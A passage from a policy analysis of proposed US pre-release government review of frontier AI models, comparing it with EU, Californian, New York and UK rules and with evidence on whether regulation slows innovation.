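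Suppose that one model in 20 has a dangerous fault that a full review would find. A law that allows the release of every model whose review is late would let through one dangerous model for every 19 harmless ones, while a law that holds them all until the NSA finishes would delay those 19 to stop the one. Officials also tend to get more blame for a disaster than for a delay, so without a deadline some reviews might take months.

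American drug law uses both approaches. A company that wants to test a new drug on people can usually begin 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. But the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. Early trials involve few patients and the agency can stop them, so a mistake does limited damage.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. If a review is late, releasing a closed model is a tolerable risk because the developer can still withdraw it. Congress could keep the bill's rule for closed models but require a finished review before release for open-weight models whose abilities go beyond anything already public.

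The earlier invented figures, 41 lives lost to a 30-day delay and 280 deaths a year averted by a working safeguard, can be used to estimate roughly when a review is worth its delay. Suppose a review could find that a safeguard does not work, and the developer would otherwise take a year to notice. A 30-day review then saves more lives on average than are lost to the delay if the chance of finding such a failure is above about 15%. For a 60-day review, the chance must be above about 29%. A year is plausible, since Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

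The NSA's expertise is in codes and hacking, so it would have to borrow experts on viruses and nerve agents. Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That argument is good for secret nuclear or intelligence matters but weaker for virology, where much of the expertise is in universities and organisations such as SecureBio.

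Gottheimer said the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. By mid-November, the bill was before two House committees. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

Other proposals face the same deadline. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous discoveries, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to the Gladewater Mirror article *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill would not delay releases, but the government would often learn of a danger only after the model was in use. OpenAI endorsed biosecurity bills in September 2026.

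A longer proposal, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in July. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years, so developers would have one set of rules instead of several. If Congress weakened the audits during those three years, people would have neither strong federal audits nor the suspended state laws to protect them until the suspension ended.

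### Europe, the American states and the UK

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies under those rules since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that could cause large-scale harm, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is one of them. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, but they do not need official approval to release a model. A voluntary code that helps companies comply lists CBRN weapons among the risks to assess.

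California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, published safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with making CBRN weapons, and to describe their assessments when they release a model. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident. California's law also provides for planning a public computing centre, which would help researchers who cannot afford their own.

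The UK has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with developers, and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The government is also paying for defences, including the new AI Biosecurity Lab. The institute has built up considerable expertise through this arrangement, but it can neither require a developer to submit a model nor block a release.

The table compares these arrangements with the American ones.

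| Arrangement | Trigger | Duty | Delay before release | Firms covered | Treatment of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | NSA finds advanced hacking ability | None; developers may offer early access | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Those that volunteer | No separate rule |
| US export letter, June 2026 | Commerce's judgement of one company's models | Get a licence for foreign users | None, but 18 days' suspension after release | Anthropic | No exemption |
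| American AI Security Act (bill) | New or substantially modified covered model | Give the NSA access and follow its recommendations | 30 to 60 days, plus time for changes | Developers of covered models | Would depend on Commerce's rules |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | No fixed period | Any that offer such models in the EU | Exempts models made only for research |
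| California's law | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Publish safety plans and assessments, report incidents | None | Mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Few academic models are large enough |
| UK testing | Agreement with the developer | None in law | None in law | Those that agree | No legal duties |

The laws now in force require developers to explain their practices but not to delay releasing their models. The only suspension in the table came from a private letter, which contained no standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand.

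The computing thresholds spare universities and small companies from paperwork, but they also miss most biological AI tools, including Evo 2. Exempting research also leaves out many of those tools, because academics build them.

The EU and California also pay more attention to missed dangers than to wrongly blocked research. Both make developers report on dangers and serious incidents, but neither makes them count the harmless scientific questions their safeguards refuse. A developer that blocked every biology question could comply fully with either law. Regulators could require developers to publish how often a safeguard blocks legitimate research, alongside how often it misses dangerous requests. Developers already measure both, so the extra burden would be small.

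### Do such rules slow AI down?

Some of the best evidence that technology rules reduce innovation comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new ones fell by half. But the law applied to almost everyone who made an app, including people working alone at home, whereas the AI rules put their heaviest duties on a few very large companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff. The study is therefore a better guide to what might happen if governments extended those duties to every university laboratory.

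In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator took action against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. To study the effect of suddenly losing an AI model, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. More Italians also began using tools to get around internet blocks.

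A sudden withdrawal is therefore disruptive, but people adapt quickly, sometimes by evading the restriction. A biologist with a half-finished experiment might adapt less easily than a programmer. The study also covers a model from 2023, when people depended on AI much less than now.

A fixed review before release should do less harm than a sudden withdrawal. Delaying Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 by 30 days each, for example, would have kept users 30 days behind without widening the gap, as long as engineers kept working on the next model during each review. Development would slow if the review took those engineers away from their work, or if companies released fewer versions to avoid repeated reviews. The American AI Security Act could lead companies to release fewer versions, because it covers substantial modifications as well as new models.

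Developers have kept releasing models every few months since the European and Californian rules took effect, so the rules probably have not slowed releases dramatically. They may have slowed them modestly, but nobody can tell without knowing what developers would have released otherwise.

Supporters of regulation reply that clear rules can save time. The best evidence comes from medical devices. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent about seven months (34%) longer in the American approval process than later ones. The technology's novelty explained little of the difference. Regulators approved devices considerably faster once they had published objective guidelines. Small companies were also less likely to be first with a new kind of device, which suggests that unclear rules are hardest on them.

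AI models change faster than medical devices, so published guidelines for them would go out of date sooner. AEI's report similarly argues for starting with transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Still, companies can plan around a published deadline, unlike the letter of 12 June.

Government testing should also help, in principle. A hospital or drug company may adopt a model sooner if a government body has examined it, though nobody seems to have measured this. The Fable 5 episode gives mixed evidence. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards during the suspension and, by Anthropic's account, thought both extraordinarily strong. That finding may have helped to end the suspension. But American and British officials had also helped test the safeguards before the launch, and this did not prevent the suspension three days later, because no rule set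 out what a good result entitled Anthropic to do.

The June 2026 order does not settle this, because its test of hacking ability is classified. It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, and it would be for biology too. But the government could publish how long a review takes, what happens to a model that fails, and how a developer can appeal. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He may be right about the number of rules, but publishing these three details would place little burden on the government and tell a developer what to expect before it sets a release date.
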